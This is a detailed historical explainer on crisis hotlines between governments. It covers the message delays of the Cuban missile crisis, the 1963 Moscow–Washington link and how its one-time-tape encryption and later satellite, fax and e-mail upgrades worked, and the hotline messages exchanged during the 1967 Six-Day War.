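# Crisis hotlines between governments, from the 1963 Moscow–Washington link to AI incident channels

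## What is a crisis hotline, and why was one built after the Cuban missile crisis?

A crisis hotline is a direct line between governments, kept ready for use in a crisis. It lets each government explain what it is doing, and ask what the other is doing, before either acts on a mistaken guess. The best-known example is the line between Washington and Moscow, officially named the Direct Communications Link (DCL). On 20 June 1963, about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build it. Many other governments have since set up hotlines, and the word now covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who answers and what they may discuss.

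The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, a reference survey last reviewed in 2020, defines a hotline narrowly, as a quick link between heads of state that reduces the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. But it also lists lines between navies, air forces and foreign ministries. *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), by the security scholar Steven Miller, uses a wider definition that treats the leaders' line as the original form and the others as later varieties with different purposes.

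A line between heads of government, such as the DCL, is rarely used. Lower-level lines connect military commands. South Korea and China, for example, connected their navies and air forces in 2008 to help prevent accidental clashes. When two forces operate in the same area, the link between them is usually called a deconfliction line, and it can be busy. Miller cites press reports that American and Russian air operations centres used theirs over Syria as often as ten or twelve times a day. Other lines connect offices whose sole job is to exchange notifications, which are messages in an agreed format about an event or a planned activity. The main example is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to create in 1987. The Arms Control Association distinguishes these centres from the leaders' hotline, although the technology is similar.

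Miller describes the difference as one between managing a crisis and preventing one. An air operations officer can call his counterpart several times in a shift without alarming anyone, but a message between heads of government over the emergency line is already a sign that something has gone badly wrong.

### How messages travelled in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had placed ballistic missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade of arms shipments, which his government called a quarantine. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no direct line to each other during the thirteen-day crisis. They exchanged letters, which their embassies and foreign ministries sent by cable.

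Khrushchev's letter of 26 October has become the standard example of the delay. To end the crisis, he proposed that Soviet ships carry no more arms to Cuba and that the United States declare it would not invade, which he said would remove the need for Soviet military specialists on the island (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). General accounts often say the letter took about twelve hours to reach the Americans and be decoded. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) gives more than twelve.

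Archival records put the delay close to that figure. A messenger brought the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff translated it and sent the translation in a telegram marked 7 p.m.; the original followed by air pouch. According to the source note in the Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a volume of declassified documents, the first section reached the department at 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at 9 p.m. The heading on another copy, reprinted in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), records that the text was sent on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. The opening of the letter took a little over eight hours to reach Washington, and the complete text took about eleven and a half to reach the president's staff. "About twelve hours" is therefore fair for the whole letter, but "more than twelve" overstates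 it. If the time on the telegram is a good guide to when the translation was ready, sending the full text from Moscow to Washington took about nine of those hours.

Because of the delay, Kennedy's crisis committee lost the working day of 26 October. The Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm) met in Washington at 10 a.m., seventeen minutes after the letter had reached the embassy, and nobody in the room knew that Khrushchev had made an offer. The members debated whether to extend the quarantine to petroleum and whether to fly night reconnaissance over Cuba, dropping flares. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested telling the Cubans and the Soviets about the flights in advance to avoid a reaction. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, opposed any public announcement of the surveillance, and Kennedy postponed the night flights. With a link that worked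 in minutes, the committee could have had the offer that same morning, allowing for translation. The members knew they had a communications problem, and according to the record of the meeting, a subcommittee was already working on it with the Defense Communications Agency.

Deliberation in Washington took about twice as long as transmission. Kennedy sent his answer at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, almost twenty-three hours after the White House had received Khrushchev's letter. While the ExComm was discussing its reply, a second message arrived, which Moscow made public at once. Khrushchev now also wanted the United States to dismantle its Jupiter missile bases in Turkey, the historians Fursenko and Naftali recount in *Using KGB Documents*. Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and could only speculate about which one reflected Soviet intentions.

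How much the delay contributed to this depends on why Khrushchev wrote again. The historian Michael Geselowitz, writing in IEEE-USA InSight (2018), attributes the second offer to a belief that Washington had ignored the first. If that is right, a faster link might have prevented the second offer. But Geselowitz cites no document for the motive, and Fursenko and Naftali describe the second letter simply as a demand for more. If Khrushchev had already decided to ask for more, a hotline would only have delivered the demand sooner.

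Kennedy chose to answer the earlier letter. His reply, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962), was cabled to Moscow for delivery to the highest Soviet official available. His staff also gave a copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington and released the text to the press. The reply left out Turkey, which his brother Robert, the attorney general, discussed privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Robert Kennedy told him late that night that an unarmed American plane had just been shot down over Cuba, that the military wanted permission to shoot back, and that the president needed an answer as soon as possible.

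On 28 October, Khrushchev had his agreement to withdraw the missiles broadcast by radio from Moscow. Kennedy replied to the broadcast, writing, "The official text has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, reported to Moscow that day that his own instructions had arrived an hour and a half after the radio announcement, and that he had blamed a delay at the telegraph station when he explained this to Robert Kennedy (Dobrynin, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA*). According to a popular story, Dobrynin had to send his secret telegrams by Western Union bicycle messenger. *The Secret Deal*, on the educational website Awesome Stories, repeats it, but is a much weaker source than the ambassador's cable.

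Private intermediaries were faster than the embassies but much less reliable. On 26 October, John Scali, a journalist at ABC News, had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB station there. Scali told the State Department afterwards that Feklisov had proposed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took this to be the first concrete Soviet offer. The ExComm then interpreted Khrushchev's letter in light of that offer. This mattered because Khrushchev's only definite promise in the letter was that future ships would carry no arms.

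Fursenko and Naftali found strong signs in the KGB's files that the Soviet government had never initiated the proposal. Feklisov wrote in his report to Moscow that Scali had wondered aloud about such a deal, and he did not take the remark as a formal American offer. Each man thus attributed the idea to the other. The misunderstanding did no visible harm because the final settlement looked much like what they had discussed, but Kennedy's advisers had come close to treating a lunch conversation as Soviet policy.

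Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet official in Washington, carried messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys until the crisis. According to an editorial note to a November 1962 cable from Dobrynin (1962), the brothers dropped him once they concluded that Moscow had used him to pass on false assurances that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba. Robert Kennedy's meetings with Dobrynin replaced this back channel.

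The confidential official route was slow, and the fast routes were either public or unofficial. Messages broadcast on Radio Moscow reached Washington immediately, but a leader who bargains over the radio commits himself in front of his allies, his generals and the press. Scali could carry a message across Washington in minutes, but nobody could be sure whom he or Feklisov spoke for. A private line that both governments recognised as authoritative would have solved these problems, though it might not have shortened the time the two leaders needed to decide.

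### The idea before the crisis

Several people had proposed such a line years earlier. One was Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had advised the Defense Department on nuclear war and whose theory of bargaining between adversaries gave communication a central place. He credited Peter George's 1958 thriller *Red Alert*, later the basis for the film *Dr. Strangelove*, with making governments take the idea more seriously. In the novel, an American general launches an unauthorized nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, also campaigned for a link. He urged both 1960 presidential candidates, Kennedy and Richard Nixon, to support it, and approached Khrushchev about it when the Soviet leader was visiting the United States.

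Gerard Smith, then head of the State Department's policy planning staff, sponsored the proposal inside the government. Others in the department objected, as did people in the US military and the Kremlin, and nothing came of it. Miller dates the first unsuccessful attempt to 1958.

By the summer of 1962 both governments had included better communications in their official disarmament proposals, according to the State Department's narrative *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In September 1961 Kennedy presented the UN General Assembly with a disarmament programme that listed "failure of communication" among the risks for an international commission to study. In April 1962 the United States submitted a draft treaty outline that included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March 1962 had no such provision, but Moscow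 added a similar one on 16 July, three months before the crisis. These provisions were part of rival plans for general and complete disarmament. The main obstacle was now the Soviet Union's refusal to separate its measures from the rest of its plan, rather than outright opposition, so the two governments could not agree on a communications link without agreeing on disarmament.

### From working paper to memorandum

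When the crisis ended, Kennedy called for urgent work on disarmament, giving priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and banning nuclear tests. The Department of State's *Editorial Note* quotes this passage from the last paragraph of his message of 28 October. A hotline was less pressing to him, but the two governments agreed on it first because it was much easier to settle.

On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The paper, "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response." It proposed a group of measures, including communications links between major capitals, and suggested that governments could adopt them together or one at a time. This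 meant governments could set up a hotline without first agreeing on a disarmament treaty.

The American drafters also declined to list the occasions for using the link. They thought it should generally be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, but they saw no need or advantage in specifying every case in advance. They added that using it for other matters would not make it less effective.

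On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union announced that it accepted the proposal. This surprised Washington, according to Miller, who draws on the memoir of Mason Willrich. Willrich drafted the instructions for the American negotiators and attributed the Soviet move to the impact of the missile crisis. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy argued that a direct link would help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". The two delegations in Geneva signed the Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link on 20 June.

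The memorandum limited no weapons, so it is better described as what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that lowers suspicion between rivals without limiting their arsenals, than as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, as Miller calls it. On the day it was signed, Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party cited the hotline as evidence that the Democrats were soft on communism.

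The memorandum required each government to arrange for the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and promptly deliver any message from the other government to its own head of government. An annex specified the route, a telegraph cable with a radio circuit in reserve, and how the two sides would share the costs and exchange equipment. The link was "for use in time of emergency", and each government could decide for itself what counted as an emergency. Neither leader was required to send a warning or to answer one.

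## How did the Moscow–Washington link work, and how has it been rebuilt?

The two governments had the link running ten weeks after they signed the memorandum. In July 1963 the United States sent four sets of teleprinters to Moscow on the plane of its envoy Averell Harriman, and the Soviet machines reached Washington in late August. A teleprinter is a typewriter that sends each keystroke as an electrical code to another machine, which prints the same character. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the blog Electrospaces, dates the opening to 30 August, as does the Arms Control Association. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* gives 13 July, probably by mistake, since that is the day the American machines left for Moscow.

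### One message, from the White House to Moscow

To write to Khrushchev over the link in early 1964, the American president and his advisers would have drafted the message in English. The White House had no terminal yet, so his staff would have had to get the text to the National Military Command Center in the basement of the Pentagon, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the American end. A 1985 presidential directive required the president to approve each message explicitly and two people to take part at the terminal, so that nobody could send one by accident.

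At the Pentagon, an operator typed the text on a teleprinter with a Latin keyboard. A cipher machine mixed the signals with random characters from a punched paper tape. The scrambled text travelled to London on TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable. There it passed through a telephone exchange in tunnels from the Second World War, then continued through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Since the wire crossed four other countries, the privacy of the message depended on the cipher.

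The reserve radio circuit ran through Tangier, Morocco. The memorandum's annex, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required both terminals to be able to switch promptly to radio if the wire failed. Normally, the operators used the radio for messages about running the link.

In Moscow, a second cipher machine, loaded with an identical tape, removed the random characters, and an American teleprinter printed the message in English. Soviet staff translated it and passed it to Khrushchev. The teleprinter's location is uncertain. Most accounts put it in the Kremlin, but according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev as party leader, once told American journalists that it was in the Communist Party headquarters across Red Square.

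The teleprinters ran at about 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, roughly 3,000 words long, would have taken about 45 minutes to send, compared with about nine hours by embassy telegram. Translation would have added to both times.

### Why the line carried text, and why each side wrote in its own language

The designers chose written messages over telephone calls, which would have been even quicker, because they did not want the leaders talking to each other in an emergency. On the telephone, each leader would have had to rely on a hurried interpreter and reply immediately. A written message gave him time to read a careful translation and consult his advisers before answering. It also gave both governments a record of the exact words.

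Security was another obstacle to a voice link, because engineers in the 1960s could hardly scramble speech well enough for conversations at this level. Crypto Museum adds that neither government could have shared a secure voice system without revealing secret technology. Such a system also would not have solved the problem of hurried interpretation.

Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. The two governments therefore exchanged teleprinters so that each terminal could handle both alphabets. A leader's own words reached the other capital untranslated, and the recipient's experts could go back to the original if a phrase was ambiguous. If the sender had supplied only a translation, it might have contained an error that the other side could not detect. The recipient's translators could still make mistakes, but they worked for the leader who had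 to act on the message, and he could ask them what else a word might mean.

The idea of a "red telephone" comes largely from films. In *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, both released in 1964, an American president speaks to his Soviet counterpart by telephone. Washington did have red telephones, but they belonged to an internal network that connected the president with American military commanders. The Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta has displayed a red telephone with a placard calling it the Moscow hotline, a label that Crypto Museum says is wrong. In 2010 Barack Obama joked that he and the Russian president could finally throw away their red phones because both now had Twitter accounts.

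Serious accounts repeat versions of the myth too. DW's *Ukraine war* (2023) correctly describes the original equipment as a teleprinter, but claims that the leaders used ordinary telephones during the Six-Day War of 1967. The declassified Soviet message that opened their exchange on 5 June was a written text sent over the hotline.

### How the one-time tape kept messages secret

The cipher machine was a Norwegian model, the ETCRRM II. Teleprinters represent each character as five binary digits, or bits. The machine compared each bit of the message with a random bit from the key tape, then sent a 0 if they matched or a 1 if they differed. Engineers call this operation "exclusive or" (XOR).

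Take the letter A, which in the standard teleprinter code is 11000, and suppose that the next five bits on the key tape are 01101:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Message character | 11000 |
| Key | 01101 |
| Sent over the line | 10101 |
| Same key, applied in Moscow | 01101 |
| Character restored | 11000 |

The second step works because combining a bit with the same key bit twice leaves it as it was.

Someone tapping the cable would have recorded 10101 and learned nothing from it, because all 32 possible five-bit keys are equally likely and each would produce a different character. The key 01101 gives A, but 00101 would give 10000, which is E. Likewise, for every text of the same length as the message, some key would turn the intercepted signal into that text, and the eavesdropper cannot tell which text was sent, however much computing power he has.

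The method is unbreakable only if the key is truly random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. If an operator used the same stretch of tape for two messages, an eavesdropper could combine the two intercepts to cancel out the key. This would leave a mixture of the two texts, from which a skilled analyst could often recover both. Operators therefore destroyed each tape after use, and the two governments had to keep supplying new ones. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, supplied the tapes on the American side.

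The link's security depended entirely on the one-time tape, so neither government had to show the other a secret cipher. Anyone could buy an ETCRRM II for about $1,000, and a Soviet engineer who took one apart would have learned nothing about how the United States protected its other communications. The United States supplied Moscow's machines, and the Soviet Union paid for them. The Norwegian manufacturer, which Crypto Museum describes as neutral, was a subsidiary of the American company ITT. But where the machines came from mattered less than who made the keys, and each side prepared the tapes for its own messages.

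Accounts differ on how the tapes travelled. According to both technical histories, American couriers took them to the US embassy in Moscow, which passed them to the Soviet terminal, and Soviet couriers took theirs to the Soviet embassy in Washington for the American terminal. The 1963 annex reverses this, assigning tapes bound for Moscow to the Soviet embassy in Washington and tapes bound for Washington to the American embassy in Moscow. The histories may describe actual practice. Under either arrangement the keys were delivered by hand through the embassies, so the link still needed working embassies, although it was meant to bypass them.

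### The staff and the hourly tests

Six teams of two worked rotating eight-hour shifts at the Pentagon, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A commissioned officer fluent in Russian, known as the Presidential Translator, led each team. The teams normally reported to the general or admiral in charge of the command centre, but when a real message arrived, they locked the doors and reported directly to the president. Civilians staffed the Soviet terminal.

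The translator first read an incoming message at sight to judge how urgent it was. If it was urgent, he had the president called on a secure line and translated the message aloud. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation to the White House, and he and State Department translators prepared the official text afterwards.

Real messages were rare, so the staff spent most of their time on tests. Washington sent one every even hour and Moscow one every odd hour. The first American test, on 30 August 1963, was the typing exercise about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, followed by the ten digits, which uses every letter and number key. Moscow replied with a description of the sun setting over the city. Later tests were usually poems, stories, or passages about nature, music and art. Both sides avoided politics so that nobody could mistake a test for a signal.

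With this timetable, the operators at each terminal expected a message every two hours, and a missing one revealed a fault. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it. Without the tests, the operators might have discovered such a break only when a president needed the line. Regular traffic also showed that the key tapes at both ends were still synchronized, and gave the translators daily practice in each other's language. It probably also made it harder for an outsider watching the circuit to tell when the leaders were writing to each other.

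Operators tested only the stretch between the two terminals. When the first Soviet crisis message arrived in June 1967, after almost four years of these tests, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon. He had assumed it ran to the White House. McNamara ordered a quick connection, and the White House later received its own terminal, which could send and receive messages and lock out the others.

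### Satellites, fax, voice and e-mail

The broken cables were a good reason to add a route that did not cross farmland, and on 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits. The United States provided one through Intelsat, a commercial system, and the Soviet Union provided the other through its Molniya II satellites. Under the technical terms in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, each country paid for the ground stations on its own territory and for transmission over the system it supplied. The link continued to use one-time tape. Each side could set up several terminals, provided that only one was connected at a time. The Americans had a reserve terminal inside Raven Rock Mountain, the Pentagon's backup site.

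The satellites took more than six years to enter service. The Americans built a station for the Soviet satellites at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Because these satellites moved across the sky, the station had to switch the circuit from one to the next every four hours. The Soviet side built a second Intelsat station near Lvov because of severe winter weather. The new circuits opened on 16 January 1978. The two governments then closed the radio link through Tangier and kept the cable as a backup. In 1980 they replaced the ageing teleprinters and cipher machines with newer models that worked in the same way.

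In May 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed adding facsimile, or fax, to the link, after a study Congress had ordered on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The two governments agreed to the addition on 17 July 1984. Fax let leaders send maps, charts and handwritten letters, and it was faster than the teleprinter, which needed about six minutes for a page of 400 words. How much faster is unclear, because *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* gives 6 to 15 seconds a page for fax machines of this type but 40 seconds for the model installed. Encryption worked on the same principle as before, with random data on floppy disks instead of paper tape.

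Sources disagree on when fax entered service. According to both technical histories, the equipment was in place by mid-1985, and a press photograph from that November shows it in the Pentagon terminal. The narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1984) and the Arms Control Association both say fax became operational in 1986. Some accounts give 1988, when the operators switched off the teleprinters. These dates probably mark different stages of the same change. The agreement called for test operation over Intelsat first and a move to the Soviet satellites later, and the operators ran fax and teleprinters side by side for several years. The best-supported date for the start of official service is 1986.

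The two governments added a separate line for speech in 1990. President George H. W. Bush had telephoned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, three days after taking office in January 1989, and such calls became regular. On 2 June 1990 the governments agreed to set up the Direct Voice Link, a secure telephone line between the two leaders' offices that used the hotline's satellites. *From the Hotline to the first video call* (2021), also on Electrospaces, explains that officials usually schedule these calls in advance so that interpreters can be present. The written link remained for crises, because the old objection to speech was that conversations in a crisis would be unprepared.

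By the 2000s the ground equipment was out of date. The US Army modernised the Fort Detrick station in 2007, a fibre-optic cable replaced the backup wire, and the two governments connected their terminals by a dedicated computer network. Since 1 January 2008 the leaders' messages have travelled by e-mail, almost instantly, while the operators coordinate through a chat program. Messages can include scanned images and files.

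On 30 October 2008 the United States and Russia signed an agreement on a single "direct secure communications system" for the two leaderships, for both emergencies and ordinary business. Russia had proposed a similar system in 1995, with the hotline, the voice link and other government circuits on one digital network. The new agreement required the circuits to follow geographically separate paths and the two governments to re-equip the system every five years. It also terminated the earlier agreements on the hotline and the voice link, including the memorandum of 1963. The hotline continues as one service on the shared network. The network can also carry video, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held the first such call on 7 December 2021.

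### Is the link still in use?

On 20 November 2024 the Russian news agency TASS asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether the hotline created after the Cuban missile crisis was still active. He said no, adding that the two presidents now had a special protected channel, with video, on which there had been no recent contact (TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now*). Putin had lowered Russia's stated threshold for using nuclear weapons the day before, and Reuters' *Kremlin says Russia-US hotline to deflate crisis not in use* (2024) reported the remark in that context. In March 2025 Peskov said that the hotline remained in place and that the Biden administration had hardly used it (TASS's *Hotline between Moscow and Washington remains in place*).

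These statements need not conflict. In November Peskov was distinguishing the 1963 line from the system that replaced it, and in March he seems to have used "hotline" for the new system. A 2013 White House announcement, quoted by the Atlantic Council, also calls the combined system the "hotline". On this reading, the link was idle in late 2024 but had not been dismantled. Another channel was working at the time. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reported that, the day after Peskov's November statement, Russia used the nuclear risk reduction centres to warn Washington of a missile launch against Ukraine.

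The American side has continued to budget for the equipment. HigherGov's *Defense Enterprise Wideband SATCOM Systems*, a summary of a US military programme, lists modernising the Direct Communications Link among its aims and describes the work as a "must-fund effort" under an international agreement. This is evidence that the American end is maintained, but not that leaders exchange messages over the link. Under the 1985 directive, officials needed the president's authorisation to disclose even that someone had used it. When DW asked the historian Bernd Greiner in 2023 about the war in Ukraine, he said that outsiders do not know whether the link is being used.

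Peskov's remark of March 2025 appears to be the latest Kremlin statement on the hotline. Putin and Donald Trump spoke by telephone in March 2026, for the first time since December (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Trump and Putin discuss Iran and Ukraine in first phone call*, 2026). On 28 July Peskov said that Washington had not asked for another call, though lower-level contacts on Ukraine were continuing (Sputnik, *Russia-US Contacts on Ukraine Settlement Continue Steadily at Working Level*, 2026). Neither report identifies the circuit the presidents used, and a scheduled telephone call is poor evidence about the condition of the written emergency link.

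## When was the link used, and what did the messages change?

Any list of the hotline's uses depends partly on what governments have chosen to release. Miller describes the public record as uneven. For the Six-Day War of June 1967, historians have the texts, the minute operators sent and received many of them, and the recollections of people who were in the room. For the India–Pakistan war of 1971, they have an American message and a three-sentence Soviet reply. For several later crises, they have at most a participant's remark.

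Sources disagree about when the link was first used. The Department of State describes the message that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent on 5 June 1967 as the first "substantive" one. Some accounts date the first use to 22 November 1963, the day of Kennedy's assassination. Both could be right, since a bare notice of Kennedy's death would be a use of the link but hardly a substantive message. There is no firm evidence that the leaders used the link to deal with a crisis before June 1967.

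Relying on participants' memories instead of the message texts is risky. In 1968 *Reader's Digest* published an account of the 1967 exchange based on interviews with participants. According to JTA's *Readers Digest reports Kosygin hot line pressure on LBJ*, the magazine reported that Kosygin angrily used the line on 6 June to demand that Israel withdraw in the Sinai, and hinted that the Soviet Union would otherwise intervene. In the declassified messages, his explicit threat of military action came on 10 June and concerned Syria.

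### The opening exchange of the Six-Day War

Israeli aircraft attacked Egyptian airfields at about 2 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967, and within hours Jordan and Syria were also at war with Israel. Moscow backed the Arab states. President Lyndon Johnson had advised Israel not to start a war, but his government was relieved that Israel was winning. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 20 hotline messages before the fighting ended on 10 June. The messages and surrounding telegrams are in *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, a chapter of the State Department's series of declassified documents.

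Johnson and Kosygin had not used the hotline in the weeks of rising tension before the war. Miller cites two historians, Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who take this as a sign that Moscow had no interest in calming things down. But Johnson had written to Kosygin on 28 May about the Strait of Tiran, which Egypt had announced it would close, so the two leaders may simply have thought letters were still fast enough.

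The first American approach on 5 June also went through normal channels. At 5:25 a.m. Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent a message to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, calling the reports of heavy fighting astonishing and asking for quick action in the UN Security Council. Rusk did not yet know who had attacked first, though he told Johnson by telephone that he guessed it was Israel. The two men agreed to write to Moscow without waiting to find out. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces the record of that call.

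Kosygin replied over the hotline in a message that the Johnson presidential library dates to 7:47 (*Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*) and that reached Washington at 7:59. He agreed that the fighting should stop immediately and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967), sent at 8:57, Johnson promised to use all his influence to end the hostilities. Neither message corrected an error, and Rusk and Gromyko could have exchanged the same assurances, but within 70 minutes each leader had the other's personal word that he wanted a ceasefire.

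Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador to Moscow who advised Johnson during the war, recalled that the Russians asked more than once when the president would be at the machine and would not begin until he was there. The American operators asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Davis recorded this story in *Memorandum of Conversation* in 1968. The archived text of Johnson's reply begins "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so if Thompson remembered correctly, an operator probably changed the greeting.

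The link was much faster than the cables of 1962. The State Department volume gives full timings for seven of Kosygin's messages:

| Date (June 1967) | Sent from Moscow | Reached Johnson | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6:07 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8 |
| 7 | 8:18 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 16 |
| 8 | 9:48 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 43 |
| 8 | 12:20 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 10 |
| 10 | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 |
| 10 | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 |
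| 10 | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 |

All times are Washington time and include a quick translation. The slowest message took 27 minutes just to travel between the terminals, and the reason is not in the record.

### A false accusation, and a ceasefire vote in New York

On the morning of 6 June, Johnson tried to use the line to correct a false report. Egypt had accused American carrier aircraft of joining the attack, and crowds had attacked US diplomatic missions in several Arab cities. Johnson told Kosygin the charge was invented and asked him to correct Cairo, adding that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel.

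It did not work. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt repeated the accusation on 9 June, and the next day Johnson was still asking the Soviet government to state publicly what it knew. Kosygin had not been misinformed, so a message to him had no error to correct. The people who believed the accusation were in Arab capitals, and if Moscow had told them the truth, it would have embarrassed an ally in the middle of a military disaster.

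In the same message, Johnson asked Kosygin to support an American draft resolution in the Security Council calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Kosygin took about eight hours to answer. By then the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, had agreed in New York to a simple ceasefire that did not mention withdrawal. As Thompson put it, Kosygin now wanted to get away from that resolution. Johnson's advisers were surprised and delighted. They decided to hold the Soviets to the simple ceasefire, and that evening Johnson wrote to Kosygin that their ambassadors had agreed on a short text and the Council had adopted it unanimously.

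Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the version that included withdrawal if Moscow had taken it up in time. He attributed the outcome to a communications problem on the Soviet side. If he was right, the week's most consequential misunderstanding arose within the Soviet government. Kosygin could reach the White House in minutes, but he and his ambassador in New York were not working from the same position. On 8 June he again asked Johnson for an Israeli withdrawal.

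### The notice about the USS Liberty

On the morning of 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. For about two hours the Americans did not know who was responsible. Aircraft from the Sixth Fleet, the US naval force in the Mediterranean, were about to fly towards Egypt. Soviet ships were watching the fleet, and the Soviets might have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

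Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington at 10:15 a.m. to say that eight aircraft from the carrier *Saratoga* were on their way only to investigate. At 10:45 the Pentagon received a report from the defence attaché in Tel Aviv that Israel had attacked the ship by mistake, and Kohler called the chargé again at 11:00 to tell him. Johnson's hotline message to Kosygin, with the same explanation, went out at 11:17 and reached the Soviet terminal at 11:24, more than an hour after Kohler's first call.

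The message was also inaccurate. Johnson wrote that the flight's "sole purpose" was to investigate. But in *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* (1967), the fleet commander had declared the attackers hostile and authorised his pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship. He had ordered armed aircraft to launch from the *America* as well as the *Saratoga*. At 10:40 a.m., 37 minutes before the message went out, the fleet had ordered the carriers to recall all strikes. The drafters in Washington may not have known about the recall, since the State Department said it understood that the aircraft had turned back by 11:25.

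Even so, the notice seems to have worked. At 12:20 p.m. Kosygin replied that he had received the message and had immediately passed it to Nasser. He thought *Liberty* was a type of ship, so Kohler telephoned the embassy to explain that it was the ship's name. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that the exchange was one of the reasons the link existed. Thompson called it a very successful use of the link and thought it had made a big impression on the Russians.

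There is no evidence that Moscow was alarmed before the message arrived, so nobody can say that it averted anything. But it addressed a problem suited to the hotline, a sudden military movement that the other side could see but not interpret. The telephone call to the embassy had already delivered most of the facts. The hotline added the president's personal assurance and, within about an hour, a reply from Kosygin that he had passed the explanation on to Cairo.

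The more important correction came from Israel. When Rusk protested to the Israeli ambassador that day, he also thanked him for Israel's quick admission that it had attacked the *Liberty*, which he said might in itself have avoided very serious consequences. Until that admission, the fleet had orders to fight whoever was attacking the ship.

### The Soviet warning of 10 June

By 10 June the fighting had stopped in the Sinai and Jordan, but Israeli forces were still advancing on the Golan Heights in Syria. Kosygin's message of 8:48 a.m. was the most threatening of the war. He wrote that if Israel did not stop within the next few hours, the Soviet Union would "adopt an independent decision", which might lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". He proposed to warn Israel that Moscow would otherwise take necessary actions, "including military". He ended by asking for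 Johnson's views.

Johnson met his advisers in the White House Situation Room for three hours that morning. Each side wrote in its own language, so Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, later said he had never heard people speak so quietly in a meeting of that kind. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, left to pressure the Israeli ambassador.

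Some in the room wondered whether the Soviets were testing them and whether a polite reply would look like backing down. Johnson nevertheless sent a calm reply at 9:39. He described the American appeals to Israel, passed on an Israeli assurance that the firing had stopped, and asked Kosygin to press Syria to stop as well.

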